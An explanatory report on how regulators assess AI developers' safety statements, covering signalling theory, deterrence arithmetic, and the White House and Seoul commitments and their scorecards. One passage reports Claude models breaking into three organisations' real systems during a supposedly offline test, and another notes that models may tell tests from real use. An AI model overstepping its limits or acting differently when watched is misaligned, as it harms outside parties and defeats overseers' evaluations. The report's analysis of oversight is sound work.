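# How regulators judge whether AI developers act responsibly, and how companies present their safety work to them

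## What regulators look for, and why a safety statement is hard to test

A few companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build frontier models, the artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Governments worry that these models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or could act in ways their makers never intended. Since 2023, governments have increasingly expected developers to assess those risks, limit them and report what goes wrong. The companies have responded with promises, policies and test reports. Regulators have to decide how much of this to believe, usually without seeing the evidence behind it.

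### Who judges, and what they look for

Several authorities share the job of judging AI developers. Legislatures write the duties, as the European Union did in its AI Act and California did in SB 53, a law on safety policies and incident reports. The European Commission's AI Office oversees companies that make general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of annual sales. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

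In the United States, much of the work falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that polices deceptive and unfair business practices. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October 2026. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but it had announced no legal action against either company. State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, can also sue. Eight states sued OpenAI over harm to minors from ChatGPT on the same day the FTC sent its demands.

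Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run technical tests on some frontier models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, notes that UK AISI cannot compel a company to disclose anything, demand changes to a model or block a release.

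These bodies have different mandates but look for many of the same things. They want a risk process, meaning that the company has decided in advance which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a test comes out badly, and they want evidence from those tests. They want the company to disclose failures, typically through an incident report, which is a notice to an authority, an affected party or the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They also want the company's statements about all of this to be true. The emphasis varies between bodies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers everything from risk assessment to serious incidents, while a consumer-protection agency may have no opinion on how to test for bioweapons risks but can still act against a company that lied about having done so.

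### What the companies publish

Voluntary commitments are the least binding of these documents. They are public promises, usually made to a government, that no law requires the company to keep. The pledges AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 are the standard early example.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what safeguards it then applies. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company tightens security, restricts access and monitors use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with guidance from more than 100 experts, compares twelve companies' frameworks. In the OpenAI version it describes, a model rated "High" needs safeguards, and a "Critical" rating halts further development until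 the safeguards meet a stricter standard. Nvidia scored its models from 1 to 5, and xAI set thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. A regulator therefore cannot assume that one company's "High" means the same as another's. Aviation and nuclear power state a numerical level of acceptable risk, but the frameworks typically do not.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release because of its hacking abilities, is 244 pages long, according to *The Deferral Trap*, by the University of Maryland's DGI. A card's length doesn't show how reliable it is, because the company chooses what to include.

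Outsiders can help with that, to differing degrees. In a third-party evaluation, a body outside the company tests the model, often with access and scope that the company sets. An audit is more demanding, because the auditor checks the company's claims and internal practice against a stated standard and gives a formal opinion. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures a property of a system or company, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. For example, a laboratory that tries to get weapons advice out of a chatbot is evaluating it, while someone who checks the company's records to confirm that it ran the tests in its system card is verifying a claim. Their proposed audit includes both, with deep access to non-public material. It also requires the auditor to be independent of the company, which is difficult when the company pays for the audit.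 As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

### What the regulator cannot see

The company holds the models, the logs of what they did and the internal warnings from staff, while the regulator sees mainly what the company publishes. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When developers give outsiders access, they can influence the timing and scope of the review and the publication of its findings. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in a report on AI preparedness that technical knowledge is concentrated in a handful of companies and the government is trying to catch up. It also expected voluntary information-sharing to fall short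 as companies have more to lose by being open (CNAS 2025).

Regulators need verifiable claims, which someone outside the company can check against evidence the company does not control. Other fields have many of these. Rost gives the example of nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being cleverer than the people they inspect. A test can show that an AI model has a capability, but failing to find the capability does not prove that the model lacks it. Some models now also distinguish tests from real use, which makes a test that finds no problem harder to interpret, even for the company that ran it.

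The problem is worst with internal deployment, when a company uses a model in-house without releasing it, because no product launch alerts anyone to the model's existence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but cannot compel the company to disclose this information until it has established that the law applies. Requiring developers to register themselves would solve this, but the paper finds no such requirement in California's SB 53.

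An episode from 2026 suggests that victims may not raise the alarm either. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three models got into the real systems of three organisations. According to the commentator Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, the earliest incidents dated to April, and Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reread its own transcripts after a competitor's disclosure. The evidence had been in its files for about three months without its knowledge. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

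### Cheap and costly signals

A regulator that cannot inspect a company directly has to make inferences from the company's behaviour. Economists have studied such inferences since Spence asked, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), how an employer can learn anything from a job applicant's education.

Suppose there are two groups of workers. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. The employer can see how much education each worker has, though in this example education doesn't make anyone more productive. An amount of education y costs a less productive worker y in money, time and effort, and costs a more productive worker y/2. The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone with an education level of at least y*, and 1 to everyone else.

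A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y* if he gets the education and 1 if he doesn't, so he goes without it when y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2 if he gets the education, which is better than 1 when y* is below 2. For any requirement between 1 and 2, therefore, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct. At y* = 1.5, for instance, the education would leave the less productive worker with 0.5, so he prefers the wage of 1, while the more productive worker keeps 1.25.

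If education costs the same for both, either everybody finds it worthwhile or nobody does, and the employer learns nothing from it. A signal distinguishes people only if it costs less for those who have the quality in question, which Spence called his critical assumption.

Publishing the sentence "we take safety seriously" has no downside for either a careful or a careless company, and both gain if the regulator believes it, so both publish it. A regulator who thought beforehand that half of all developers were careful should still think so after reading it. If something deterred nine out of ten careless companies from publishing the sentence but deterred no careful ones, the same regulator could put the chance that a given author is careful at about 91%. The same words are evidence of care only if careless companies are less likely than careful ones to publish them.

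In practice, a safety statement may cost a careful company more than a less cautious rival, because the careful company also pays for the safety work. Brundage and colleagues write that less cautious rivals "can make similar claims at lower expense". This would be the reverse of Spence's condition, which requires a credible signal to cost less for the companies that deserve to be believed.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the idea of signalling to AI. It treats a signal as costly if going back on it will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially, and it describes four ways this can happen. A company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, which makes a retreat embarrassing. It can sink costs at the start, for example in large testing facilities.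 It can accept instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of its systems. Or it can take on reducible costs, which are paid up front but can be recovered over time depending on what the company does next, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

By Spence's standard, however, a costly signal helps a regulator only if it is harder for a careless company to send than for a careful one. Building a testing facility doesn't meet this standard, because a rich and careless company can do it as easily as a rich and careful one. Opening the internal logs to an outsider is a good candidate, because the harm to the company depends on what the logs contain. The Mythos Preview decision is harder to judge. Anthropic gave up the income from general sales of the model, but it still supplied selected technology partners, and the announcement also advertised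 how capable the model was.

Some signals are easier to fake than others. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which approaches AI through evolutionary game theory, uses the example of poisonous frogs. Harmless frogs copy their bright colours, which makes the colours less informative to predators. A signal that can be copied can stay useful if sending it takes resources, so long as honest senders have enough of them.

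### When a penalty deters a false claim

A regulator can create the missing difference in cost by punishing false statements. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a careless company, in whatever units one likes, and that the authorities catch a false claim with probability 0.1. If the penalty is 50, the company expects to lose 0.1 × 50 = 5 by lying and to gain 10, so it lies. The penalty has to exceed 100 before the lie stops paying. In general, deterrence requires

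probability of detection × penalty > gain from being believed.

This assumes the company keeps its gain even when caught. If it had to give the gain back, a penalty above 90 would be enough.

The less information regulators have, the less likely they are to detect a false safety statement, and the larger the penalty needed to deter one. If the chance of detection fell from one in ten to one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be ten times larger, but actual penalties have ceilings. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a fine at the EU's limit of 3% of annual sales deters only lies worth less than 0.3% of annual sales. American precedents are smaller. In 2024 two investment advisers agreed to pay the US securities regulator, the SEC, a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026).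 With the same chance of detection, a penalty of that size deters only lies worth less than $40,000.

Raising the odds of detection is therefore often the more promising option, though it costs the regulator money. In the game-theoretic model of *Both eyes open* (2023), better vetting catches more unsafe companies and lowers their payoffs, and some companies behave safely only if they see that regulators have invested in good vetting. This result comes from a model rather than data on real companies, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

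The condition leaves out several important factors, including reputation. A company caught lying may lose customers and goodwill as well as having to pay the fine, so a fine below 100 could still be enough. Reputation works best as a deterrent when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, as large developers and regulators do. But it suffers only if somebody discovers the lie, so this deterrent depends on detection just as the fine does.

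Heavy penalties can also silence careful companies if regulators punish honest mistakes as they punish lies. Suppose a careful company's safety claim turns out to be wrong one time in twenty, and the odds of detection are the same as before. Its expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 times the full penalty. If being believed is worth 10 to this company too, it will make the claim as long as the full penalty is below 2,000. Penalties between 100 and 2,000 therefore deter the careless company but not the careful one, which is the separation Spence was looking for. Above 2,000, neither company makes the claim. A regulator that can tell honest errors from lies can punish lies more heavily without silencing careful companies, but it needs internal records to tell them apart.

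A careless company may also avoid punishment by making no safety promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which only companies that break a safety promise can be punished, so an unsafe company that promised nothing counts as "honest" and goes unpunished. Outside the model, a company could get much the same protection by keeping its promises vague.

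Finally, customers, investors and governments all read a company's safety statements. A company that is believed can gain something from each of them, while the penalty for misleading them may come from just one. They may also interpret the same statement differently. A warning that a model is dangerous can reassure a regulator that the company is watching for risks and persuade an investor that the product is powerful.

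This suggests four questions to ask of any developer's safety statement. What did the authorities expect of the company? What did the company say, and was it specific enough that it could be false? Who could check the statement, and where would their evidence come from? What happened, or would have happened, if the statement was untrue?

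## The White House commitments of 2023 and the study that scored them

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their AI models for dangers, protect them from theft and tell the public about their limitations. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. These were the first major commitments leading AI companies had made to a government. Four researchers later checked the commitments almost phrase by phrase for public evidence that the companies had kept them.

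### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments in three pages. The most detailed concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find what harm it could do. Companies would have both their own staff and independent experts do this testing, and give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias. They would also "work toward" sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments, and set up or join a forum to do this.

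On security, the companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. They would limit access to people who needed it for their jobs, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. They would also offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses in their systems.

The other four commitments concerned public trust. Companies would develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated audio and images. They would publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety tests, limitations and effects on society. They would also prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

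Some of these promises are specific enough that a company could clearly break them, such as the promise to have an insider-threat programme for its model weights. But the companies also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children", and it is hard to say what would count as breaking either promise. The watermarking commitment covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

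The scope was narrow too. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. Read literally, this allowed a company to release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without red-teaming it or publishing a report. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

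The document did not specify a monitor, deadline or penalty. According to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to use "every lever" the government had to enforce the commitments, but acknowledged that they defined no recourse against a company that fell short. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do it.

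The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action", and the companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre similarly described them as a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. A year later the United States still had no binding rules to make companies follow through, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

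### How the researchers scored them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model at that date.

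The White House text does not define what counts as meeting a commitment, so the researchers had to write their own criteria. To get the point for limiting access to model weights, for instance, a company had to show that only authorised staff who needed access to the weights themselves had it. OpenAI received the point because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Inflection had said that it restricted access to data and code, which did not meet the criterion.

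Weight security has two other indicators. OpenAI earned a point for building secure research environments to protect its weights, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence of an insider-threat programme, so the company scored two out of three. Across all eight commitments, scored the same way, OpenAI received 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%, the highest score of any company.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What earned them | What was missing |
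|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Tests in the system card for its o1 model; a network of outside testers | Nothing |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | Industry forum; early access to models for the US government's testing institute | Nothing |
| Weight security | 2 of 3 | Secure research environments; access controls | Insider-threat programme |
| Reporting by outsiders | 2 of 2 | Bug bounty, described as covering model issues | Nothing |
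| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Watermarks; a detector for its own images; work on a shared standard | Nothing |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Capabilities, prohibited uses, safety tests, societal risks, adversarial tests | Full account of limitations; appropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | Safety framework; privacy measures; child-safety partnerships | Evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
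| Society's challenges | 2 of 3 | Cancer-care project; AI courses for teachers | Help for citizens to understand AI |

Some of the scoring decisions could have gone the other way. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, aimed at voters and vulnerable communities. No company got the point that this fund could have earned. OpenAI missed it because the fund's description mentioned understanding what AI can do but not AI's nature, limitations and impact.

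Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, which they call substantial agreement. But companies received the point in roughly half of all cases, so two scorers assigning points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The full team settled the remaining quarter by discussion. They attributed much of the initial disagreement to ambiguity in the White House commitments, which made it hard to judge whether a company had done what it promised.

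### What the scores show

Anthropic followed OpenAI with 80%, then Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.3% in the results section of the published paper, 54% in its abstract and 52% in the abstract on the journal's website.

The lowest average was for weight security, at 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The results section gives 22.9% instead, and the difference is due to Palantir's score. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Changing its score to zero lowers the average to 17% and raises the number of companies at zero from ten to eleven.

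Default marks raised other scores too. Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2%, but half the companies got full marks by default because they made no audio or image models that would need a watermark. Among the eight that made them, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment. Palantir's detailed score of 14 points includes seven given because a commitment did not apply to it. Without those seven indicators, it would have 7 points out of 23, or about 30%, instead of 47%.

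The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership earned points on two of the 30 indicators, which could account for up to 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The gap doesn't show that joining the forum makes a company more responsible.

The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on average (69%) than those that joined in September (44.6%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. If those practices predate July 2023, companies earned many of their points for things they would have done without a promise. The scores do not distinguish these from changes that the commitments caused.

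### What a zero means, and what a full score means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work but published too little about it. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Google scored zero for storing its model weights securely, though a technology company of its size is unlikely to have left them unprotected.

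The companies did not always give useful answers when asked directly. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked them in December 2024 for statements on their progress. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described how the company encrypted its customers' data, which is different from protecting model weights. Google replied that it kept its models on its own infrastructure, where it could apply its general security framework. It did not mention limits on access to the weights or a programme to detect insider threats, although it had promised both.

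In Amazon's reply, Schrantz wrote that the company had worked with others on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This could have changed Amazon's score, since it had received zero for external red-teaming on the evidence available four weeks earlier.

A full score can overstate a company's safety work, because it shows that the company described a practice, not that the practice was good. OpenAI got all three points for red-teaming, two for the tests in its o1 system card and one for its network of outside testers. A few months before o1 came out, an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the tests of another model, GPT-4o, into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Transformer cited this as an example of weak implementation. The scoring rules excluded press reports,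 so an account like this could not have lowered OpenAI's score even if it had been about o1.

The accounts of OpenAI's bug bounty conflict more directly. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points because it had expanded the programme to cover problems with its models. But Transformer reported in mid-2024 that the programme excluded such problems, citing Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies. A rule change later that year would not explain the conflict, because the OpenAI document behind the two points dates from 2023. At least one of the two accounts must be wrong or incomplete, and a regulator would have to read the programme's terms to find out which.

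Wang and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclosed, because they made the promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. The researchers recognise that companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. Their argument is most convincing for the commitment on public reporting, where the promise was to disclose, so a company could break it by staying silent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five reported safety tests that met the researchers' standard, which required tests for severe dangers and not just for bias or offensive language.

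A company could score zero without having broken its commitments. The companies that made commitments in July 2023 promised reports only on models more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but the researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that may well have fallen outside that scope.

The reply is weaker for model weights, because the companies never promised to publish their security arrangements and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harming themselves. The 17% average is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not confirm how most companies protected their models, but it is a poor measure of how secure those models were.

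### Two other scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2023 edition inspired the White House study's method, scores developers on 100 indicators. They cover what went into a model, such as data and computing power, as well as the model's properties and how people use it. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall may be due to the researchers revising the indicators and adding companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. IBM came first with 95, although it had scored only 53.3% on the White House commitments. A company can be very open about how it built a model and still publish little about red-teaming or the security of its weights.

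The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts reads public documents and companies' answers to a survey, then awards school-style grades in six areas. In July 2025 Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December 2025 Anthropic kept its C+, while OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. The other five companies received grades in the D range.

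The grades therefore rose slightly while the transparency scores fell. Both results can be true because the indexes cover different companies and measure different things. Expert graders can mark down a safety plan that exists but is poor, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot do. But another panel might grade the same plan differently, and both indexes depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

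### The case for voluntary promises

Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step because governments can secure promises faster than they can pass laws. Promises also let policymakers see how possible policies work in practice, and a badly designed pledge is easier to change than a statute. Companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal, and legislators can copy the ones that work.

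The commitments gave 16 companies with very different businesses nearly the same list, so Palantir took on a commitment about the weights of frontier models, although it apparently didn't build any. In September 2024 the White House obtained separate commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft duties that fitted their products. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments in this way more generally. They also want each commitment to state what evidence would show that a company had met it, and suggest that companies report their progress after six months. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its commitments to its actions, although the researchers stress that the page is not proof that it met them.

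The commitments could be a useful prototype only if somebody measured how they performed, but the White House set up no way to do that. The first comprehensive assessment came from academics more than two years later. By then 16 companies, including many of the White House signatories, had signed further voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing could not suffice indefinitely and that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

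### What happened in the chemical industry

Wang and colleagues found little evidence so far on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better. The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to principles and management codes on pollution, plant safety and openness with the public, but in practice the association did not punish those that fell short.

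King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemicals that industrial plants release. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the level expected for its size and line of business. Then they tested whether members of the association improved faster than chemical companies outside it.

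Members improved more slowly than non-members. The members had also tended to pollute more for their size, which suggests that the programme attracted companies with a reputation to repair. King and Lenox took the results as a sign that self-regulation is difficult without explicit sanctions. A member that did little could still benefit from the programme's reputation, because its customers and neighbours could not easily tell it from a member that did a lot.

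The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to join the association, so members and non-members may have differed in ways that the data do not capture. If the programme put pressure on the whole industry, non-members may also have reduced their pollution, which would hide some of its benefit. Responsible Care also covered more than toxic releases, and a company could have reduced its risk of a serious accident without reducing its routine pollution. AI developers differ from chemical companies too, because there are far fewer of them and the public watches the largest ones closely.

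King and Lenox could compare members of the voluntary programme with non-members because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners joined. The plants supplied the figures themselves, so the register was not an independent measurement, but both groups reported on the same terms and the association could not decide what went into it. Wang and colleagues had no such register for AI, so they had to judge the companies' promises by what the companies had chosen to publish.

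## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the safety policies companies wrote and rewrote

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained promises from 16 AI companies to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would explain when a model would be too dangerous to release or even to develop. The earlier White House commitments had set no deadline and had not made companies decide in advance which risks would be too great. Most of the large American developers published a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI later rewrote theirs in ways that gave them more freedom to carry on, yet both companies slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026 without being legally required to.

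### What the companies promised

The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* were more international than the White House's. They included Zhipu.ai from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea and Mistral AI from France, along with the best-known American developers. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later, bringing the total to 20.

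In the central promise of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company agreed to define the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. For instance, a company might decide that it could not tolerate a model that helps an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company also agreed to check how close its models were to the threshold and explain how it would keep the risk below it, perhaps by blocking certain answers or protecting the model's weights from theft. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard was good enough.

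Under this scheme, a company can still release a model that has a dangerous capability. It can sell a model that can produce instructions for making the virus if it judges that its safeguards will stop people from getting them. The company's judgement of its safeguards therefore matters as much as its tests of the model.

The companies chose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies had to write theirs without waiting for the shared ones. The commitments set one standard for the companies' thresholds, that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

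Because the science was changing, the Seoul commitments also accepted that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publicly explained the changes and their reasons. This created an ambiguity that became important in 2026. A company that gives up its promise to stop and publishes its reasons could argue that its approach has evolved, but a critic could reply that it has abandoned the commitment, because the change was not due to better science.

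Several people who welcomed the commitments expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, told the UK government that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments laid a foundation for domestic regulation.

### Who published a framework

Unlike most of the White House promises, the Seoul commitment had a part that anybody could check, which was whether a company had published a framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors technology companies, graded all 16 original signatories that month. It found that ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the commitment in public. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. These grades are one organisation's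 judgement of quality.

METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index of the frameworks. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had eleven, of which xAI's was still a draft. In December 2025 METR had twelve:

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
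| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published safety frameworks, including 10 of the original 16. The commitments covered only frontier models, which some of the other eight may not have been building. That is hard to argue for Zhipu, now called Z.ai, or for Mistral, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) included both among nine leading developers. On evidence collected up to June 2026, the index found that Z.ai still had no published framework. It gave Mistral an F for its safety framework and recommended that it publish a full one.

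Not all twelve policies resulted from the promise, since Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, months before the Seoul summit. But Meta published its framework in the week before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably had some effect.

A regulator also learns little about a framework's contents from the fact that it was published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, though the Seoul text had called for both. The frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds in METR's sense.

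*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The median framework scored about 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would score 54%, three times as much.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published its framework on time. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a model card, Google's name for a system card. A short card followed about three weeks later. Google said that the first release had been experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

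In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, and to commit to a timetable for publishing its safety tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by UK AISI and other outside testers.

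Both sides could defend their positions because the Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they implement their commitments, but doesn't define deployment or set a date for publishing results. Google could have done all its tests in time and still left the public without the results for three weeks.

The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because people face a model's risks from the day they can use it, whatever the company calls the release. But no organization was responsible for deciding who was right, and Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

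### How a safety framework works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold.

In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reaches High in biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that testers look at what the model adds to what a novice could do without it. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. A comparison with last year's chatbots would make each new model look like a small step, even if the total help had become enormous.

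Developers then test their models. They ask the models difficult laboratory questions and compare the answers with experts'. In uplift trials, they study how much a model helps novices with a relevant task. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, because a cursory test will make a dangerous model look safe. Only seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to do this.

When a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. At the Critical level, which for biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must also meet that requirement while developing the model.

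OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group to decide whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leadership can override it, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the group may review its decisions and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives.

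OpenAI also decides when to change the framework. All twelve companies in METR's comparison have a procedure for updating their policies, which is sensible when nobody has much experience of the risks. But the same company writes the rule, runs the test, judges the result and can then change the rule.

The wording gives a company further room at each step. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same trial showed that a model's help was "meaningful". In its framework of February 2025, Meta offered to protect a dangerous model from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", which could excuse almost any decision. xAI instead set numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of them to a decision about release. A regulator might therefore be able to prove that a model had crossed a threshold and still find that xAI had made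 no specific promise about what would happen next.

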